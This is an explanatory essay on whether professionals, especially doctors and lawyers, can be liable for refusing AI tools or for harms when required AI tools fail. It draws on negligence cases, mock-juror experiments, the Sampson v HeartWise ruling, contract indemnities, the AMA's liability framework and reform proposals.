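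The statement does not bind any court, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects this one to be persuasive. The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the head of civil justice in England and Wales. He had already argued in a 2024 speech that professionals could be liable for not using AI, so the statement is not a wholly independent endorsement of the idea. Six other lawyers drafted it, and the taskforce consulted the public in January and February 2026, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*.

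### What courts have decided so far

Clyde & Co, Browne Jacobson and Mishcon de Reya cite no judgment that found a professional negligent for not using AI. Neither does Berz, who discusses the English medical negligence cases at length. A lower court or a court in another country may have made such a ruling that they don't mention. Vos wrote in the statement's foreword that few cases about AI harms had yet reached the courts. In the United States, the economist Anton Korinek thinks AI is on its way to becoming part of the standard of care but is "not quite there yet", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*.

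The first lawsuit over the use of a technology often comes years after its introduction. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from the Chicago area, where the gap was more than ten years for ultrasound, eight for CT scans and four for MRI.

English courts have already found doctors negligent for not using older technology. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor visited a man who was still unwell after a head injury and did not send him back to hospital for tests. An expert witness defended that decision, but the court found the doctor negligent because even a small risk of bleeding in the brain made it illogical to leave the man at home. A patient could make the same argument against a doctor who did not use an AI tool. But sending someone for an established hospital test is easier to defend than relying on software that nobody has tested on similar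 patients.

### When one side wants the other to use software

Lawyers have argued for more than a decade about predictive coding, a forerunner of today's legal AI. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for the relevant ones. With predictive coding, lawyers mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from their choices and ranks the rest.

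In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a woman suing the city for discrimination at work wanted it to search its files with predictive coding software. The city preferred keyword searches. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck, who in 2012 had been the first American judge to approve such software, agreed with her that it was generally cheaper and better than keyword searching. But he refused to order the city to use it, because the side that holds the documents is usually best placed to decide how to search them. He wrote that declining to use the software might one day be unreasonable, but was not yet.

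Nine years later, in *Gormsen v Meta*, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal also left the choice of method to the lawyers handing over the documents. But according to Vandercruyssen and Drawbell's *The evolving standard*, the tribunal recognised that advances in the software can change how thorough a search the other side can reasonably expect. In the English business courts, parties who decide against such software already have to explain why, particularly if they have more than 50,000 documents to review. That rule may be why the taskforce chose document review for its solicitor example.

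*Hyles* does not settle whether a lawyer can be negligent for refusing AI, because the city's opponent was the one who wanted the software. A client could complain that their own lawyer ran up a needlessly large bill. Suppose a solicitor's staff read 200,000 documents at 50 an hour, and the client pays £40 an hour for this, or £160,000 in total. If software costing £20,000 would have left only 50,000 documents to read, the total would have been £60,000. The client could claim the £100,000 difference if they could show that the solicitor should have mentioned the software and that they would have agreed to use it.

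### What American ethics rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, does not require lawyers to use generative AI. It advises them to learn about the tools relevant to their work so that they can make an informed choice about whether to use them. It adds that lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently.

The opinion is stricter about fees. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool information to draft a court document, she may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours she saved. Charging the same flat fee as before may also be unreasonable if AI has made the work much faster. She generally cannot charge a client for learning a tool she will also use for other clients.

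These rules reduce the profit from using AI under hourly billing. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and cuts a ten-hour job to four hours loses $1,800 in fees unless she finds other work or raises her rate. The fee rules alone give her little reason to adopt AI, although her clients may have a strong reason to want her to.

The opinion is advisory, and the states make the binding rules. Breaking an ethics rule does not automatically make a lawyer negligent, though a court may treat it as evidence of negligence.

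### The case for a duty to use AI

The argument for a duty to use AI is strongest when a tool is cheap, effective and easy to obtain, like the radios in *The T. J. Hooper*. If a doctor misses a cancer that an available tool would have found, the patient suffers because the doctor chose not to use it. As Berz notes, Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require diagnostic machines in some areas once the machines were demonstrably better than doctors.

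Vos (2024), in *Damned if you do and damned if you don’t*, argued that the law expects professionals to follow widely recognised practices, and that those practices will come to include using AI in every field. He gave the examples of a doctor who refuses to use an available AI tool to diagnose cancer and an accountant who does not use one to check for fraud during an audit. He also expected clients to refuse to pay people for work that a machine could do almost for free.

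But Vos admitted that it would be hard to know when a tool was good enough. He asked how a court could decide that a professional was careless to use an AI that was 95% accurate but not one that was 99% accurate. In an overall accuracy score, a misspelled name also counts as much as a missed tumour.

Good trials could answer part of his question. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading caught more cancers than reading by two radiologists, without more false alarms. A Swedish clinic that refused the same software would need to justify its decision. An American clinic, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, would have a stronger reason to refuse, because the trial did not test adding the software to a single radiologist's reading.

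### The case against it

Berz argues that better average accuracy alone does not create a duty to use AI, because it does not show that a particular doctor's decision was unreasonable. A doctor deciding whether to use a tool needs to know more than its average score.

The first is how often the tool will be wrong about her own patients, who may differ from the people whose records its developers used. Berz thinks regulatory approval gives less reassurance about this for AI than for drugs. A tool can also improve results on average while making them worse for a minority, such as patients with a rare condition.

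The second question is whether the tool is better than the doctor. Software that beats the average doctor may not beat an unusually good one, and developers seldom publish the figures a doctor would need to compare herself with the tool. Berz called this comparison "a daunting task" in *From Optional to Obligatory* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024), because each clinician has different skills and experience.

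This second point is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who doesn't know whether the tool is more accurate than she is can't know that her own judgment is better. English law also judges her against a reasonably competent doctor, not against her own ability. Still, the patient has to prove negligence, so the doctor benefits if nobody knows whether she or the tool is more accurate.

Berz would accept a duty to use AI under stricter conditions. The tool would need regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on whether treatments work and are worth their cost. Doctors would also need enough information about the tool's data and limits to judge when to use it. Once those conditions were met, a doctor who refused to use the tool would have to give a good reason, and general unease about AI would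 not be enough. She could say that the tool was unavailable, that it was not designed for patients like hers, or that her patient had refused it.

This approach would protect doctors from having to use an unverified tool, at least at first. But on whether doctors must follow a tool's advice, Berz's article accepts that professional custom may eventually replace formal endorsement. If doctors adopted a tool because it was free and their colleagues liked it, a doctor who refused it could have to justify herself even though no independent body had tested the tool.

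The taskforce's test has the same weakness, because it relies partly on expert evidence about what competent professionals do. Browne Jacobson has told professionals that the age of AI as an optional extra "may be coming to an end". If that warning leads enough cautious professionals to buy AI tools, Gibson's doctrinal feedback could begin before any court has found a professional negligent for not using AI.

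Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, two lawyers at Hogan Lovells who wrote about the draft statement, do not think refusing AI will often be negligent today. A professional may have good reasons to refuse, including confidentiality, cost, unreliability or a client's instructions. They advise professionals to think those reasons through when they decide, instead of inventing them after someone sues. Writing a short note for the file costs much less than buying and checking a tool, and might preserve the defence.

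### Would the AI have made a difference?

Even if a doctor should have used AI, a patient in England must show that using it would probably have prevented the harm. Higher average accuracy may not prove that. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 20 of every 100 tumours and software misses 12. If the radiologists also missed all 12 of those, the software would have found only 8 of the 20 tumours they missed, which is less than half.

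| Which tumours the software misses | Radiologists' 20 misses that it would have caught | Chance for a patient whose tumour a radiologist missed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 that radiologists also miss | 8 | 40% |
| 12 that radiologists find | 20 | 100% |

The software is equally accurate in both rows, but the patient in the top row would probably lose, because English law normally requires a chance of more than 50% and this patient's is 40%.

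In a 2002 case about contraceptive pills, an English court considered a different test, which was whether the defendant had doubled the patient's risk. That test would not help this patient, because working without the software raises the chance of missing a tumour from 12% to 20%, which is less than double.

The patient's lawyers could run the software on the old scan to see whether it finds the tumour. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce expects expert witnesses to fill some gaps in the evidence with experiments. But the supplier may have updated the software since the scan, and a version from 2028 could find a tumour that the 2026 version would have missed. The patient would also have to show that the radiologist would have acted on the warning and that earlier treatment would have helped.

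Courts sometimes help claimants when the defendant's breach is the reason they lack evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels on its ships, so the court looked more favourably on the evidence of a worker who had lost his hearing. A patient might similarly argue that a doctor who never ran the AI should not benefit from the missing result. That argument would work only if the patient first established that the doctor had a duty to run the AI.

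A claimant's losses must also fall within the scope of the professional's duty. If an auditor misses a fraud that AI would have caught, the company may be able to recover the money later stolen through that fraud, but probably not its losses from an unrelated bad investment.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists

American juries often decide malpractice cases, so jurors' attitudes to AI matter as well as the legal test. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested those attitudes on more than 1,300 people. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

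| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged radiologists most harshly when AI had flagged what the radiologists missed. Learning the AI's error rate made participants much more lenient in the brain bleed case, but the smaller changes in the lung cancer case could have been due to chance. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear how often the software raises false alarms.

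Hindsight probably makes a missed AI flag look worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality. An AI flag marks the abnormality before the trial begins.

This experiment did not test refusal to use AI, because participants in the group without AI did not hear that the radiologist could have used a good tool and had chosen not to. The results mainly show that a radiologist who already has AI could face legal pressure to defer to it. To test refusal, researchers could tell some participants that the hospital had offered the radiologist a cheap, well-tested tool and that she had declined it.

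### Reading the scan twice

In 2026 Bernstein and colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health*, on whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects how jurors see a mistake. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*). Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

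The researchers did not test why jurors reacted this way. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may have seen two readings as independent judgment and a single reading as passive reliance on the software. Bernstein and colleagues also expect a second reading to improve accuracy, but say it may take longer. Two extra minutes on each of 50 scans would take up an hour and 40 minutes of a radiologist's day, and a hospital that bought AI to save time might not allow for that.

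It is also unknown whether a second reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too, according to AJMC (2026).

### Do other jurors and doctors agree?

An experiment about cancer treatment found a similar but weaker preference for following AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to decide whether a doctor was negligent.

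Participants read about a patient who had suffered harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's usual AI system had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The Americans' average ratings were:

| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
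|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Rejecting a standard recommendation looked worst, perhaps because the doctor had gone against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended something unusual, accepting and rejecting its advice looked about equally reasonable. German physicians also rated a doctor who accepted the standard dose above one who rejected it (6.03 versus 5.31). Kevin Tobia and colleagues had found the same pattern as the American results in their 2020 paper, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

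Even the lowest of these ratings is above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards the doctor in every version. Bernstein's participants were harsher, possibly because missing a visible bleed looks more like a mistake than choosing a dose does. Real jurors also hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case together, which could change their views. Bernstein warns in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that perceptions of AI are changing quickly.

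### Could fear of juries discourage adoption?

A radiologist who reads these results might decide she is safer without AI, because then nobody can show a jury an AI warning she dismissed. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, says findings like these can help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI product.

But AI can also reduce the number of mistakes that reach a jury. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten brain bleeds and every patient sues. At the rate in Bernstein's first experiment, she would lose about 5.6 of the ten cases. Now suppose she uses AI, which flags six of those bleeds, and she acts on three of the flags. She would face seven lawsuits instead of ten: three in which she dismissed a flag and four in which the AI also missed the bleed. She would lose about 4.2 of the seven.

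If she dismissed all six flags, she would lose about 6.4 cases, more than without AI, but acting on just one would bring her losses back to roughly the same level as without it. On these figures, AI increases her legal risk only if she ignores almost all of its useful flags, although the calculation leaves out the effects of following up false alarms. Some radiologists may come close to ignoring that many, since only two of the 65 surveyed said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression.

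## Who pays when a required AI tool fails?

Suppose a hospital requires its emergency doctors to use an AI tool that ranks patients by urgency. A man arrives with early signs of a stroke. The tool never receives one of his test results and ranks him as low risk, the doctor accepts the ranking, and the man waits five hours for treatment. The delay leaves him permanently disabled. He can sue the doctor, the hospital and the company that supplied the tool, but each can argue that someone else is liable, and if all three succeed, he bears the loss himself.

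### The doctor who accepted the ranking

The doctor is the easiest to sue, because she saw the patient and malpractice law has an established way of judging her. Rules that make doctors review AI output strengthen the claim against her. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations. That advice does not settle whether a doctor who had no choice bears the same responsibility.

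An employer's order to use an AI tool is not normally a defence for a doctor, because she owes her duty to the patient. But the order can affect what a jury considers reasonable. If the screen showed that a test result was missing, she will probably lose the case. If it gave no sign of this and she had two minutes for each patient, the jury may decide that a careful doctor would have made the same mistake. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* warns that doctors probably face more liability risk when they rely on tools whose developers do not explain them. A doctor can do little about this risk if her hospital chose the tool.

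Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas, think doctors get too much of the blame. In *Calibrating AI Reliance*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, they argue that this happens because people expect almost superhuman judgment from doctors. A doctor can be at fault for following the AI when it is wrong or overruling it when it is right, even though she often doesn't know how it reached its answer. The researchers want hospitals to help doctors by providing checklists, practice on simulated cases and feedback about when the AI turned out to be right.

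Their article makes an argument about how people assign blame, without counting lawsuits. Bernstein's study of mock jurors partly supports that argument. Jurors blamed radiologists more when AI had caught the problem they missed, but not when AI had missed it too.

An employed doctor rarely pays damages herself, because her hospital's insurance usually covers her. But a malpractice payment made on her behalf can still hurt her career, because the insurer must report it to a federal database that hospitals check before they let a doctor treat patients.

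### The hospital that required the tool

Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence, so if the doctor was careless, the hospital is liable too. A claim against the hospital on this basis fails if she was careful, and may fail if she works for a separate staffing company, as many American emergency doctors do.

The patient can also argue that the hospital itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals themselves owe patients certain duties, including providing safe equipment and adequate rules for patient care. Not every state allows this claim. Where it is allowed, the order to use the tool helps the patient because it proves that the hospital made the decision. His lawyer could ask whether the hospital had tested the tool on its own patients, and whether anyone had checked that the tool was receiving test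 results.

A hospital that had tested the tool and kept monitoring it would have a good defence. Even an excellent tool sometimes fails, so a failure alone does not make it negligent to require people to use the tool.

### The supplier, and a death in Alabama

The supplier knows most about the tool, but the patient has no contract with the supplier and may never have heard of it. The Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023) shows how a claim against a supplier can fail and how part of it can survive.

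Josh Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The two family doctors who owned the clinic had licensed a screening programme from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Texas, where staff entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film of Sampson's heart before he died.

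The report rated the ultrasound normal. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him in September that he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and a private autopsy attributed his death to a congenital heart condition. His widow, Alicia, sued the doctors, the clinic and HeartWise. The trial judge rejected all her claims without a trial, but the state's Supreme Court revived two of them.

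| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Revived | They had not asked the judge to reject this claim |
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | Patient care was the clinic's job, and nothing showed that HeartWise had done its own job badly |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | He had already arrived when he saw its sign and brochure |

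The licence was only part of the reason the developer, HeartWise, was not held liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that HeartWise avoided liability because the licence left medical decisions to doctors. The licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority" over patient care, and the court used it to work out what HeartWise had agreed to do. But the court also accepted that a serious mistake in one of HeartWise's reports could foreseeably injure a patient. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the rules in its software, but Alicia had not alleged a fault in either and had no evidence of one.

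Her own expert witness, a cardiologist, weakened the claim. He said the programme suited people in their fifties, and he criticised the clinic, not HeartWise, for putting a 29-year-old through it. She later argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but she had not alleged this in her complaint, and her experts had not said it either. A future patient who pleads a design fault and finds an expert to support it could do better, even against a supplier with the same licence.

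The fraud claim was also unresolved, because the court did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or whether it had caused the death. One judge would have rejected the claim because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about HeartWise from his sister, a nurse, and had not ticked the box for the internet.

In *Sampson*, unlike the stroke patient's case, the software applied fixed rules, and the doctors, who owned the clinic, had signed up for HeartWise themselves. The stroke patient's doctor could say that she had no choice. Her tool's supplier could still cite its licence and blame the hospital for failing to send the test result. The patient would need an expert to say that a well-designed tool would have warned the doctor that something was missing.

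Federal law can block some claims against suppliers. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. This protection rarely helps AI companies, because few of their products go through that review.

### What a contract can move

A hospital and a supplier can agree on who pays if a patient sues and wins, but they cannot remove the patient's right to sue, because the patient is not a party to their contract. In an indemnity clause, one side promises to cover the other's legal losses. The "hold harmless" clauses in health record contracts protected suppliers in much the same way.

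Suppose a court values the stroke patient's loss at $1 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the doctor, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the supplier. The hospital pays $700,000, which covers its own share and that of the doctor it employs, and the supplier pays $300,000. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the supplier, the hospital pays the full $1 million and the supplier pays nothing, even though it could have fixed the software.

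NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to use their bargaining power while it is a buyer's market. It recommends asking the supplier to indemnify them, carry adequate insurance, provide the information they need to monitor the tool, and waive the disclaimers in its terms of use. Insurance matters because an indemnity from a start-up with no money is worth little. But suppliers may resist broad indemnities, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide, *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*.

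A large hospital can negotiate by threatening to buy from someone else, but a doctor who clicks "accept" to use a free tool has nobody to negotiate with. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026) warned AI companies that careful clinicians will eventually read these terms and lose trust in a company that has put all the risk of its model's mistakes on them. The article may be right about careful clinicians, but a company can still grow quickly by signing up less careful ones.

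### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA published a framework for AI liability on 29 October 2026 (Muoio (2026), *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI (Vaidya (2026), *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Because so much about the tools is outside doctors' control, the association thinks it unfair to expect them to stand between AI and patient harm. The framework also targets indemnity clauses in suppliers' contracts (Bruce (2026), *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

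Bettelheim reports that two weeks later the AMA went further, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. In its new policy, the AMA also states that hospitals, insurers and suppliers should be responsible when AI they require causes harmful errors. It wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

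The part about required tools has a precedent. An earlier AMA policy, reprinted by Nashville Medical News, said that whoever mandates the use of AI should take on "all applicable liability". It also said that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm, a principle the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in 1970. In the stroke case, that principle could place liability on any of three parties. The supplier could have programmed a warning about missing data, the hospital could have checked the connection to its laboratory, and the doctor could have noticed that the patient's speech was slurred.

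The principle therefore supports sharing the loss better than shielding doctors from it completely. Other policies, which the AMA adopted in June 2026, create a similar difficulty because they are meant to ensure that AI supports physicians' judgment and does not replace it. If doctors insist on making the final decision, it is harder for them to argue that they should not be held responsible for it.

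The shield's protection would depend largely on what "as intended" means. If a supplier's instructions require doctors to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error has arguably not used the tool as intended, and the shield would not protect her. Suppliers write those instructions, so they could word them in a way that leaves almost no doctors protected by the law.

### Replies from hospitals, suppliers and patients

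Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because outsiders struggle to find flaws in systems they can't see into. That argument is fair when the fault is inside the model, but weaker when the problem is a test result that never left the hospital's own laboratory system.

Device makers are resisting new duties of this kind. AdvaMed, their trade body, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Its position concerns regulation, not who should compensate patients. The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would have protected AI developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, as long as the developers disclosed how the products worked. This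 is the opposite of what the AMA wants. The bill does not appear to have become law.

The American Association for Justice, which represents patients' lawyers, has long opposed laws that limit the right to sue. One objection to the AMA's shield is that it could leave patients uncompensated. The table uses the $1 million example. It assumes that each defendant pays only its own share, as in many states, and that the hospital stops being liable for the doctor's share unless the law says otherwise.

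| Rule | Hospital pays | Supplier pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | $700,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Doctor shielded, nobody takes over her share | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Doctor shielded, hospital takes over her share because it required the tool | $700,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

The first and last rows are the same because the hospital already pays for its employees' mistakes. For an employed doctor, the AMA's full policy would mainly keep her name out of the lawsuit. If she were independent, it would also spare her own liability insurer from paying the $500,000. The middle row shows the danger that legislators could pass the shield, which doctors want, and drop the part that makes hospitals pay.

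Patients might also find it harder to get a lawyer. American malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the damages, often about a third, and nothing if they lose. If a case against a supplier took $150,000 worth of a lawyer's time and had an even chance of success, she would need damages of $900,000 to break even. A simpler case against the doctor, with the same odds but only $50,000 worth of her time, would need $300,000. Patients with smaller injuries could have a right to sue the supplier but find no lawyer willing to take the case.

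The other objection is that doctors protected from lawsuits might check less. If the triage tool makes a dangerous error for one patient in 1,000 and doctors catch 80% of these errors, they miss 20 for every 100,000 patients. If protected doctors catch only 60%, they miss 40. Nobody has measured the effect, and doctors have stronger reasons than lawsuits to avoid harming people. Fear of lawsuits also does little good if a doctor has no time to check. A hospital that had to pay for the errors could give her more time, which she usually can't arrange herself.

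### Which reforms would relieve which pressure?

Recent laws do more to help patients sue over AI than to help professionals refuse it. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute their share of the blame. A new European Union directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from its maker without proving negligence, and the maker cannot use a contract to avoid this liability. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) describes the American rules on AI as a patchwork and notes that most do not mention healthcare.

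Reformers have other options that deal more directly with the pressure to adopt.

| Proposal | Pressure it would relieve | Where it is law |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for whoever requires the tool | Orders from employers and health payers | Apparently nowhere |
| A right to decline without penalty | Orders from employers | Partly in the EU, but not yet applicable |
| Payment only for tools with evidence | Payments that reward unverified tools | Germany, for some health apps |
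| Legal protection for following a tested protocol | Fear of lawsuits | Tried in Maine in the 1990s, before today's AI |
| Paid time for checking | Fees and schedules that assume AI | Apparently nowhere, though lawyers may bill for it |

Making whoever requires a tool liable for its failures would give a hospital a strong reason to test the tool before ordering doctors to use it. But the hospital could avoid liability by calling the tool optional and then shortening appointments so that only doctors who used it could keep up. The law would have to treat such a schedule as a requirement, and it would be hard to prove that the schedule left doctors no real choice. Liability could also discourage good requirements. A clinic that orders radiologists to use a system that succeeded in a large trial should not be worse off than a clinic that lets them choose a bad system.

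A right to decline would help a doctor whose manager insists on a tool the doctor distrusts. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI be able to decide not to use it or to override its output, but it does not expressly bar employers from penalising them for doing so. The AMA's earlier policy opposed making AI a condition of licensing, payment or insurance coverage. Neither measure would help a doctor whose schedule is based on using an AI scribe, since he can already refuse it if he accepts a longer day. The right would also need limits, because patients gain nothing when a doctor refuses a tool that clearly prevents mistakes.

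Insurers could refuse to pay extra for unverified tools. Medicare did the reverse when it paid extra for mammography software. Since 2020 German health insurers have had to pay for approved health apps that doctors prescribe. A company without enough evidence can get its app approved provisionally, usually for a year, while it gathers more. Refusing to pay extra would do nothing about free tools, which can spread without payment from insurers.

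Legally protecting doctors who follow a tested protocol could ease their fear of lawsuits, but it could also create a new mandate to use AI. Maine let doctors in a few specialties defend themselves by showing they had followed agreed guidelines, and did not let patients use the guidelines against them. Doctors hardly ever used the defence. If a law protected only doctors who followed a protocol that included AI, doctors who refused the AI would lose the protection. Such a law should therefore also protect doctors who follow tested protocols without AI.

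Paying for checking time would address the pressure that the other reforms mostly miss. Clients may still refuse to pay when lawyers bill for this time. A hospital would not need new money, because it could leave some of the time that AI saves free for checking. In the earlier example, an AI scribe saved a doctor 40 minutes a day and her manager added two appointments. If he had added only one, she would have had 24 more minutes, or just over a minute for each of her 21 notes. The hospital would have given up one $100 visit a day. Her manager would also need to find out whether she used the time to check.
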